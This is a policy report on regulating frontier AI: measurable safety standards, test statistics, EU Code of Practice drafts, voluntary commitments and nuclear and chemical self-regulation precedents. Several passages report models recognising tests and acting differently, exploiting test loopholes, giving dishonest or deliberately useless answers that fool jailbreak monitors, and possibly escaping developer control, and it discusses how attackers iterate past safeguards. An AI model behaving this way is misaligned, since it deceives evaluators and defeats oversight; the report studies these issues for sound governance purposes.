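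More than 1,400 companies provide telephone and internet services in Australia, and ACMA said codes worked badly partly because so many of them are small. Regulators can keep in touch with a handful of frontier AI developers much more easily. On the other hand, ACMA could see that something was wrong from more than 100,000 complaints a year, and a regulator trying to prevent a rare catastrophe would have no such warning.

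ACMA still thinks codes suit technical matters that the industry is motivated to solve. AI developers badly want to stop rivals from copying their models, so they might write a fairly good code on security, though perhaps not one strict enough to keep out a hostile state. They lose much less when a customer uses a model to harm somebody else, so the case for a government-written standard is stronger for misuse.

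Australia's experience with directions applies most clearly to irreversible harm. A telephone company that has failed to send out plan summaries can obey a direction to start sending them. A developer can't similarly fix the problem once its model has escaped or a foreign state has copied its weights. The power to fine developers for a first breach would give them more reason to be careful, but the fine would still come after the damage. For the most serious risks, a power to stop a release or order safeguards during development would therefore be more useful than a larger fine.

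## Can AI safety be written as a measurable standard?

A regulator that can stop a release needs to know when to do so, and a company needs to know whether it has complied. Most safety commitments help little with either, because they rely on words such as "robust" and "appropriate". Legislators could already replace some of those words with numbers that an outsider can check, particularly for security and reporting. They could also set a number for how well a safeguard must stop misuse, but a test result applies only to the kinds of request the testers tried, and people trying to get past the safeguard will try other kinds.

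### The parts of a measurable standard

Suppose a developer promises "robust safeguards" against requests for help making biological weapons. Someone has to settle seven things before anyone can measure whether the developer has kept that promise.

| Part | What it settles | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What the tester counts | The share of prohibited requests that the safeguard blocks |
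| Test population | Which cases the result has to hold for | An agreed collection of prohibited requests, from which the tester draws at random |
| Threshold | How good is good enough | At least 99% |
| Permitted error | How often the test may pass a safeguard that falls short | Less than 5% of the time, usually called 95% confidence |
| Test method | Who runs the test, and who decides whether the model helped | An outside tester sends each request once, and two biologists grade the answers |
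| Date | When the result has to be true | Before release, and every six months afterwards |
| Response to failure | What the company must then do | Withhold the model until the safeguard passes a fresh test |

The promise is now that the safeguard blocks at least 99% of prohibited requests drawn from an agreed population, shown with 95% confidence. The numbers are illustrative, and a legislature might well want a stricter threshold for weapons than for insults.

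A claim can contain a precise number and still lack most of these parts. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer announcing that its model refuses 94% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. To check that, an outsider would need the requests, the grading procedure, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. Developers typically withhold the requests, leave out the graders' instructions and don't explain why a figure like 94% is enough.

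The response to failure is often missing too. Siméon Campos, founder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks, said in his talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that no company systematically announced in advance, for all its risks, the test score at which it would stop. Without a score set in advance, a company can decide what a bad result means after seeing it.

### How many tests it takes

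The tester wants a run of requests long enough that a safeguard with a block rate of 99% or lower would block them all less than 5% of the time. If a safeguard blocks exactly 99% of the requests in the population, its chance of blocking *n* requests drawn independently at random is 0.99 to the power *n*. That chance is just above 5% for 298 requests and just below 5% for 299, so the safeguard has to block all 299.

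Testing a 99.9% standard by the same method takes 2,995 requests. The number of requests needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate the standard allows, so each extra nine in the standard requires about ten times as many.

A test that allows no failures often fails good safeguards. A safeguard that blocks 99.5% of requests lets through half as many as the standard permits, yet it would fail the 299-request test 78% of the time. A regulator can make the test fairer by using more requests and allowing a few failures. For each test in the table, a safeguard that blocks 99% of requests or fewer has less than a 5% chance of passing.

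| Failures allowed | Requests needed | Chance that a 99.5% safeguard passes | Chance that a 99.9% safeguard passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A developer that wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore has to build a safeguard much better than 99%. That may be a good thing, but legislators should realise that they are requiring it.

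The rule must also limit how many times a company can retake the test. A safeguard just below 99% passes the first test in the table about one time in twenty. If the company could repeat the test ten times with fresh requests and report only the best result, its chance of passing at least once would be about 40%.

Several hundred requests cost very little when a computer sends them and grades the answers. They cost far more if each test is a long task for an AI agent, or if a biologist has to read every answer, and 2,995 such tests might be impractical. The threshold also matters less than the number of prohibited requests a service receives. If it receives 100,000 a day, a safeguard that blocks 99% lets 1,000 through.

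### How a safeguard can pass and still fail

The same calculation gives an attacker's chance of success. If a safeguard blocks 99% of requests, a user who sends 299 independent ones has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. A real attacker should do better, because each refusal gives some idea of what to try next. Once somebody finds a wording that works, others can copy it. The safeguard might then block almost none of the requests that matter, while its average block rate over the agreed population hardly changes.

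A tester can partly allow for this by measuring effort. The standard might require, for example, that five specialists with 40 hours each fail to find a general way round the safeguard. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls for testers who are at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. But after release, thousands of users can spend far more time trying to get round the safeguard than the specialists' combined 200 hours.

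The agreed population may also be narrower than it looks. Suppose a tester takes 30 basic requests and rewords each ten times. If the safeguard treats all ten versions alike, the tester has 300 results but only 30 independent ones. Thirty independent successes without a failure support a claim of about a 90% success rate, while the 99% claim would need about 300.

Developers can train a model to pass the test, sometimes without meaning to. If the test requests, or close copies of them, end up in the training data, the model may learn to refuse those and little else. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. An independent body could keep the requests secret and replace them after each use, as examination boards do. Companies would then have to accept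 a standard without seeing the exact requests in advance.

Even a secret test fails if the model can tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, and concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder. Volkswagen's engineers similarly programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and turn on the full pollution controls only then. Coglianese (2015), in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, treated the scandal as a warning about this popular method. The problem could be worse with AI because a model might learn to behave differently during tests without any engineer intending it, in which case investigators would find no programmer who had deliberately cheated.

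Finally, the graders make mistakes. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a study by Panfilov and others in which frontier models gave dishonest answers that fooled every jailbreak monitor tested that judged only the model's output. A monitor may count an answer as dangerous when the model has deliberately given useless instructions, so these errors can make a safeguard look worse than it is, as well as better. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite research by Chouldechova and others, which found that differences in attack success rates between systems often came from how researchers measured success rather than from the attacks.

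A pass is therefore much less informative than a failure. A safeguard that fails to block well-known requests is clearly not robust, but one that blocks them all might still fail to block a new one. A low block rate is thus a better reason to stop a release than a high block rate is to approve one.

### When to regulate the result

Regulators in other fields have run into many of these problems. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017), law professor Cary Coglianese observes that almost everyone praises performance standards, but that the reasons remain "largely theoretical and conjectural" because researchers have produced little evidence about their strengths and weaknesses. He wants regulators to ask how they will enforce a performance standard, and what unintended effects it may have, before they choose it over the alternatives.

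In Coglianese and Lazer's framework, the choice of rule depends mainly on how easily a regulator can measure the result and how much the companies differ. If the result is easy to measure, a performance standard makes sense. If it is hard to measure but the companies are much alike, the regulator can prescribe a design. Management-based rules suit cases where the result is hard to measure and the companies differ too much for a single design.

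Applied to frontier AI, this gives a different answer for each kind of commitment:

- An authority can easily measure whether an incident report arrived on time, so a performance standard fits.
- Developers store model weights in broadly similar ways, and successful thefts are rare and hard to detect, so it makes sense to prescribe some of the controls.
- Safeguards against misuse differ between products, and tests measure them only partly. A company's duty to plan and test has to do most of the work, with a block rate as a minimum.
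- Nobody can yet measure well whether a model would escape its developer's control, so only management-based rules are realistic.

The framework deals with what a regulator can measure, so it covers cheating less fully. The Mercatus Center fills some of that gap in its advice on performance standards, which suggests that agencies set out in advance how they will test compliance and consider large penalties where fraud or evasion is likely or costly. This is a fairly good reason to fine a developer heavily for training a model on a secret test, even if the fine for honestly failing the test is small.

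Management-based rules also need checking. Coglianese and Crum compare them to leashes, which protect other people only while somebody holds them firmly. An official who has nothing to measure can't enforce such rules well.

### What happened to the EU's performance indicators

The EU came close to putting many more numbers into its Code. Article 56 of the AI Act required the AI Office to aim for a code containing commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". It also provided for companies to report their results against any indicators included, but "as appropriate" left the drafters free to include none.

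The first draft, in November 2024, was light on detail and left the indicators for later. The second followed in December. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained dozens of indicators, many with targets, which the drafters called preliminary. These are some of them, with the targets for larger companies and the most serious risks:

| What the indicator counted | Target |
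|---|---|
| Evaluations that are state of the art | 80% |
| Evaluations that someone has reproduced | 50% |
| Engineering hours spent drawing out a model's abilities in tests, compared with the company's largest non-safety project | 75% |
| Research hours spent on exploratory safety work | 10% |
| Business customers with a licence who report "actionable evidence" about the most serious risks | 50% |
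| Access points to unreleased weights that have the required security controls | 100% |

The last of these is a good indicator. An inspector can list the access points, examine each one and find the exceptions, and a company gains nothing by adding more of them.

Most of the other targets would have caused trouble. The draft counted an evaluation as state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best available, so an official checking the 80% target would have had to poll them. A company could also have raised its score by leaving its weaker evaluations out of the report, even if those contained useful warnings. The target for customers was stranger still, because half of them could hardly have had actionable evidence to report if a model caused no problems.

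These indicators mostly measured effort. The commitment on safeguards had no indicator, though a block rate would have been appropriate there. The drafters said they preferred to judge safeguards by their results, because a fixed list of techniques might become outdated or even harmful. That is the usual argument for a performance standard, but they didn't say what result a safeguard had to achieve.

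The same team's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had no indicators, and its opening pages told readers not to expect any in the final version. The team said it had sharpened the commitments on reporting instead. It was probably right to drop most of the indicators, but it also dropped the good ones.

### What survived in the final Code

The final text still contains many numbers, mostly deadlines, minimum periods or technical specifications. The table classifies several measures from the chapter by Samwald and colleagues.

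| Measure | What a signatory has to do | Kind of standard | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3, incident reports | Report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within 10 | Performance, but only for reporting | When the report arrived and, from internal records, when the company knew |
| Appendix 4.2, stored weights | Encrypt unreleased weights with at least 256-bit security | Design | Whether the encryption is in place |
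| Appendix 4.3, access to weights | Authorise only the people and software that need access, and check this at least every six months | Design, with a management duty | The list and the date of the last check |
| Appendix 3.4, time for testing | Give evaluators enough time, for which 20 business days is normally appropriate | Management-based | How long the evaluators had |
| 4.1, tiers of risk | Define tiers that are "measurable" and justify them | Management-based | Whether the company has defined them, and how it would measure them |
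| 6.1 and 6.2, security | Choose which attackers to defend against, and meet that goal | Performance, with a goal the company sets | Whether the defences withstand simulated attacks |
| 5.1, safeguards | Use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust" against attempts to defeat them | Performance, without a threshold | Very little until someone chooses a test and a pass mark |

Some of the security rules became more exact during drafting. The second draft called for companies to audit access to the model weights "on a regular basis", while the final version called for audits at least every six months. A company may depart from the listed controls only if its alternative achieves the same objective and it explains this to the AI Office.

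The overall security goal became less exact. The second draft set level 3 on RAND's scale as the standard for every signatory. The final Code lets each company set its own goal, as long as it covers insiders and non-state outside attackers. It mentions RAND's report only as an example of useful guidance. Campos thinks the result is still "essentially security level three". He may be right about what the drafters intended, but a named level would have left less room for argument.

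The Code also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but it lets them give either a numerical range or a description such as "moderate". Campos welcomed the requirement and hoped that governments would receive ranges, such as a 1% to 10% chance that misuse of a model kills more than a thousand people.

For each relevant evaluation, a company must send the AI Office at least five random samples of what testers asked and how the model replied. Five samples are too few to verify a high block rate. Even if the safeguard stopped all five requests, the results would support a claim of only about 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. The samples are meant to help officials interpret a company's results, and five may be enough for that. But the AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" more. With 299, it could begin to test a company's claim of 99%, although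 the samples would still come from a test that the company had designed.

### A precedent from disinformation

The second draft mentioned the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation as an influence. The third draft dropped both that reference and the indicators. The disinformation code shows what can happen when a code has many numbers but hardly any thresholds.

Under the version that online platforms and other companies agreed in 2022, signatories publish "service level indicators", such as how many fake accounts they removed, how much advertising they blocked and how many fact-checking labels they applied, often separately for each EU country. The code generally sets no target for these figures. It also included plans for "structural indicators" of how common disinformation is on each platform, which would come closer to measuring the result the public cares about.

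The code began as a voluntary scheme and became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act on 1 July 2025. The Act already requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit each year, and the audit must now cover the commitments a platform has accepted under the code. A platform can still decline to join, or join without accepting every commitment.

This conversion let outsiders check the numbers, but it didn't supply the missing thresholds. An auditor can trace a figure back to the platform's records, examine a sample of removed accounts to see whether the platform counted them the same way as last year, and confirm that a promised system exists. But if a platform removed ten million fake accounts, the auditor can't tell whether that was most of them, because nobody knows how many there were. A rise to twenty million could mean better detection or simply more fake accounts.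 The first auditors under the new arrangement could therefore verify much of what platforms did, but had little basis for judging whether it worked.

AI developers could easily reproduce this problem. The claim "We blocked two million dangerous requests last month" can be audited, but readers can learn almost nothing about safety from it without knowing how many dangerous requests got through. A planned test avoids this problem because the tester knows exactly how many prohibited requests the test included, though real users may behave differently. A good standard would require both a test with a known total and records from actual use, and would make the company explain any large gap between them.

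### Thresholds now, or only later?

Many researchers think evaluation is too immature to carry legal consequences. Their strongest evidence is that models increasingly recognise tests, which can undermine any threshold. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also described global risk frameworks as immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks". Vishwarupe and colleagues point to Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies ran their own evaluations, but the company had redacted important sections and outsiders couldn't reproduce the main safety results. If that was the most open release available, as they suggest, a regulator would struggle to compare two companies' scores fairly.

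A bad threshold could do harm because companies would spend money on passing it, the public would take a pass as proof of safety, and officials might feel unable to act against a model that had passed. Tests also become less effective over time, and the second draft of the EU Code would have required companies to review their evaluations at least every six months and drop those that no longer worked.

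Supporters of earlier measurement reply that most of these problems concern what a model might do, whereas much of safety concerns what the company does. An inspector can find out today whether a developer encrypts its weights, how many days outside testers had, or whether it tested for every risk in its own framework. Such requirements would also be familiar to the industry. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. These passages don't prove that the companies follow the practices they describe, but they make it harder to argue that the practices are impossible.

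Campos describes how Anthropic changed one of its security commitments shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic had promised in its framework a level of security that covered insider threats, then changed the definition so that it no longer covered them. The company said its view of the risk had changed, while Campos suspected that it wasn't ready to meet the original standard. Outsiders could spot the change because the original promise was specific, but they couldn't prevent it because Anthropic had set the standard itself.

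The supporters are right about security and reporting, and legislators have little reason to delay making those duties exact. But officials may come to concentrate on whatever is easy to count. A developer could encrypt everything, file every report on time and still release a model that helps a novice make a weapon. Measures of test coverage have a similar weakness, since a company can test badly for every risk on its list.

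A regulator could start by requiring comparable test results for safeguards and dangerous capabilities, without setting a pass mark. Every developer would run the same tests, using requests an independent body chose, and report the number of tests, the failures and the method of grading. After a few rounds, the regulator would know how much scores vary and whether they predict problems after release. It could then set pass marks for the tests that had proved useful, in a code or technical standard that it can revise.

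In the meantime, a company should not be able to rely on evidence that nobody else is allowed to examine. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a similar rule for research papers. Authors would publish their test materials where that is safe, and show them to confidential reviewers where it isn't. If they could do neither, they could still describe the result, but could not use it to claim that a model is safe enough to release. A regulator could apply the same rule to developers without setting any thresholds. For example, a developer that wanted to cite a 99% block rate as evidence of safety would have to let someone else check the figure.

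## Do companies keep promises that carry no penalty?

Since 2023, AI companies have mostly kept promises that carry no penalty when those promises cost little or help their business. They have been much less reliable about expensive promises, which several companies have delayed, narrowed or withdrawn. Older industries have a similar record, although America's nuclear operators show that companies will sometimes follow demanding rules that the law doesn't require.

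### What signatories did about the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 pledges. They split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each question that could be answered yes from its own publications up to 31 December 2024. Leaks and press reports didn't count.

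The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13%. Scores also varied widely between pledges.

| Pledge | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models got full marks, and the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations |
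| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk that the pledge lists |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

(The study gives both figures for security. The difference comes from Palantir, which has zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another.)

A company may have scored low because it didn't publish what it had done. Only the pledge on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons to keep their defences against theft secret. Some of the 16 companies also do very little model development. The zeros for security are therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could steal the weights. The score for public reporting is better evidence of compliance, because failing to publish comes close to breaking that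 pledge. Every company advertised its model's abilities, but most left out the safety tests.

The pledges were also hard to score. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers. Two people guessing at the same overall rate would have agreed on about half. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams. Companies sometimes scored themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta, for instance, said it had met the pledge to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models, but the researchers had already credited that material under public reporting.

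The study can't show whether signing changed what the companies did, because it has no scores from before the pledges and none for companies that never signed. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. But the researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary practices were already closer to the pledges.

The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades reflect the reviewers' own view of adequate safety, so a company could keep every promise and still do badly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long campaigned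 on catastrophic risk and that four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose business users can add their own safeguards. The grades are thus weak evidence about broken promises, but the index also records what each company did about its Seoul commitments, which is much easier to check.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are an unusually good test because one of them had a deadline. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris on 10 February 2025.

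*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows that soon afterwards ten of the original 16 had published a framework, although xAI's was only a draft. Of the other six, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu AI had published nothing similar.

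The timing suggests that the promise had some effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) grew out of an August 2024 review of three frameworks. Soon after the deadline there were 11 frameworks, including one from a company that had signed late. Some developers would surely have written a framework anyway, partly because the EU was drafting its Code, but several published close to the date they had promised.

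After the deadline, progress nearly stopped. Only one more signatory, Nvidia, had published a framework by December 2025. Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The deadline carried no penalty, and only the companies that were fairly willing acted on it.

Publishing a framework was also the easiest part of the Seoul commitments. The Midas Project (2025), the group that later accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, judged that ten of the 16 companies had failed to fulfil at least one part of the commitments, including some that had published a framework, such as Meta. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

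*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based mostly on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so the typical developer could have scored about three times as high by promising only what other companies had already put in writing.

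Companies and their critics have also disagreed about when a safety report is late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, called it experimental, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company told *TIME* magazine that it was keeping them. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported a similar worry among civil society groups about the company's new way of releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

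Both companies had some basis for defending their conduct. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), require a company to assess a model before deploying it and to be open about how it carries them out. They set no deadline for publishing each model's results. They define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but each company decides which of its own products meet that definition. A promise to publish a report on the day of any public release, experimental or not, would have settled the Gemini dispute in advance.

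### Rewriting the promise

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. The Seoul text allows this if the company publicly explains its reasons. But it also commits companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards can't keep the risk below their own thresholds, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue to do so.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind, originally contained a similar promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise lasted from September 2023 until version 3.0 removed it on 24 February 2026.

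Anthropic (2026) gave an unusually frank account of why. The policy had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company began using them in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. But Anthropic had expected its tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, and they didn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests weren't strong enough to show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared.

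Anthropic also concluded that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited RAND's view that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining the highest safeguards in a way that made them easy to meet, but said this would have defeated the purpose.

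The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of Anthropic's plans became public goals that it will grade itself on, rather than firm commitments. In return, it promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. None of its models yet required outside review when it announced this.

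Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Strictly, Anthropic withdrew the promise before reaching the point where it would have had to pause. Its reasons are also serious, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the original promise was valuable because it would apply when stopping was against the company's interests. Other people can't safely rely on such a promise if the company can cancel it shortly before that point.

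Other developers have changed their frameworks with less explanation. The table draws on comparisons by Stelling and colleagues and by the Future of Life Institute, and on Anthropic's own account.

| Framework | What became weaker | What became stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The promise to pause alone went, and many plans became non-binding goals | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances |
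| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 to 3.0 | A threshold for speeding up AI research lost its example of doubling the 2020–24 pace, and the company may now weigh how much risk it adds compared with its rivals | Recent updates cover manipulation, misalignment and use inside the company |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | A commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards disappeared, and "would" often became "may" | A finished policy replaced the draft |
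| Meta, by June 2026 | The promise to pause became weaker | More detail on threats, and a promise to publish how it wants its models to behave |

The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, too, had weakened its promise to pause. All four leading American developers in the index had therefore weakened the most demanding promise in their frameworks, though several improved their reporting or covered more kinds of risk. Some also made their safeguards depend on what competitors do, which invites a race to the bottom.

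Google DeepMind and xAI seem to have the weaker defence under the Seoul text, because Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several of the two companies' changes. Anthropic gave up more, but it announced and explained its changes, as it had promised to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and 8 July 2026, as many as the company had issued before version 3.0. Anyone who wants to hold the company to its commitments therefore has to check which version was in force at the time.

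### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

AI companies have been making these promises for only three years, but the American chemical industry has a longer record. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies everywhere lost public trust. In 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care and required every member to follow its codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The association had no outside inspectors at first, and in practice it didn't expel members that fell short.

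In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used official records of toxic releases from about 3,600 American plants between 1987 and 1996. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted heavily for their type were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

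The first of those findings shows why a simple comparison can mislead. If dirtier companies join, members will look bad even when the programme helps them, and if cleaner companies join, the programme will get credit for what they were already doing. King and Lenox partly addressed this problem by tracking the rate of improvement over time. Members may have had some other reason to improve slowly, but the result does not support the idea that signing the codes made plants cleaner.

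In two 2013 papers, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used the make-up of each company's industry to estimate whether the company would join. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* they found that membership raised toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* they found that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds. These estimates depend on the assumption that the make-up of an industry affects a plant only by making membership more or less likely, which is hard to prove.

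If both results are right, the same programme worked for one kind of harm and failed for another. A plausible explanation is that the companies put more work into the promises that protected themselves. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and draws news coverage, while steady pollution mostly harms people who live nearby.

### When self-policing is more than a gesture

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) asked when companies that promise to police themselves actually do it. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Short and Toffel studied industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see what happened after a plant committed to police itself.

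Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had volunteered under an explicit threat of sanctions, or if they had a poor record of obeying the law. The first two findings are fairly compatible, because a plant that volunteers only to escape a particular threat has little reason to follow through once the threat goes away, whereas regular inspection gives every plant a continuing reason to do so.

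Here too, some of the difference may come from who volunteers, since a plant that comes forward without a threat probably has managers who care more. The same promise may therefore produce much less when it is extracted from a reluctant company. The finding still helps a regulator with few inspectors decide which promises to believe, because past conduct is a better guide than the wording of the latest commitment.

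The study shows that voluntary effort and enforcement can support each other, but it can't show that self-policing works without law. Every plant in it was subject to the Clean Air Act, and companies can only commit to finding violations when there are rules to violate.

### Why nuclear operators listened to their own institute

The strongest case for rules without penalties comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO couldn't fine anyone or take away a licence. Joseph Rees (1994) explains in *Hostages of Each Other* why its members obeyed it anyway.

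INPO wrote detailed standards for running plants and sent teams to check each one against them every year or two. The inspectors, some of them borrowed from other operators, spent about two weeks watching people work, then gave the plant a rating and a report. The report was confidential, so staff could speak fairly openly. The public didn't see the ratings, but the industry's chief executives did, so at their annual meeting the head of a badly run plant had to sit among colleagues who knew about its problems.

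Those colleagues had good reason to care, because they believed that another serious accident anywhere could close the whole industry. Federal law also required every reactor owner to help pay for a disaster at someone else's plant if the damage exceeded the ordinary insurance. The industry's mutual insurer made INPO membership a condition of cover and eventually began considering INPO's ratings when it set premiums. A poor inspection could therefore raise a company's premiums, even though no statute attached a fine to it.

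Nuclear plants also had a regulator that could shut them down. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without much result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to close. INPO then told the company's board that its managers were to blame, and the top executives left. Peer pressure helped to change the leadership, which the order alone might not have done, but it worked only after the order.

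Performance improved a great deal. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and between one and two by 1990. Every operator joined INPO, so the improvement can't be explained by only the safest companies signing up, but there are also no non-members to compare them with. Over the same period, the government tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. INPO very probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused.

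### Could frontier AI have its own INPO?

The nuclear and chemical programmes each began after a disaster and had the support of nearly all the large companies in their industry. The table compares them on the points that seem to explain why one worked better, and adds frontier AI as it stood in early December 2026.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the early 1990s | Frontier AI developers |
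|---|---|---|---|
| Experts inspect inside the company | Yes, every year or two | No | Some outside testing, and under the White House Accord an auditor that each company hires |
| A bad result reaches someone who can make it hurt | Yes, through fellow executives, the insurer and the regulator | Rarely | The company's own board under the Accord, or the AI Office in the EU |
| One company's failure costs the others | Heavily, and partly by law | Through the industry's reputation | Through reputation and the prospect of new laws |
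| Companies can afford to help one another | Yes, because most were local monopolies | Less easily | With difficulty, because they compete for the same customers |
| A regulator can stop the activity | Yes | For some breaches of pollution law | In the EU, while American powers are patchy |

Frontier AI has one advantage, because its handful of companies could agree on an inspectorate more easily than dozens of electricity companies did. The attacks by AI models in July 2026 may also have given them a mild version of the shock that electricity companies had in 1979, since the Accord followed about two months later.

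Competition is the biggest difference between the nuclear and AI industries. A nuclear operator lost nothing when a plant in another state became safer, and it could usually pass the cost of its own improvements on to its customers. An AI developer that delays a release may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Engineers from one developer could hardly spend two weeks inside another without learning its secrets, and close cooperation might raise antitrust problems. A joint inspectorate would therefore need its own staff, skilled enough for the companies to respect them.

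The Accord also doesn't connect an audit to anyone's insurance premium or require a developer to pay for damage that a competitor's model causes. Governments or insurers could create those links without fining anyone for breaking a voluntary promise. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that failed inspection, though it would first need to know how to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

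The American government can still intervene when safety commitments are voluntary. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the department acted under export controls and cited national security, so a developer can't easily tell whether keeping or breaking its safety commitments would affect its chance of receiving such an order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission more effectively backed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, because operators knew what the commission regulated and roughly what would make it act.

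These conditions matter more for some commitments than for others. Developers have commercial reasons to protect their model weights from theft, which suggests that many of the zeros for security in the study by Wang and colleagues arose because companies didn't disclose their security measures, more than because they lacked them. Companies also largely keep promises to report what their models can do without enforcement, because the reports serve as advertising.

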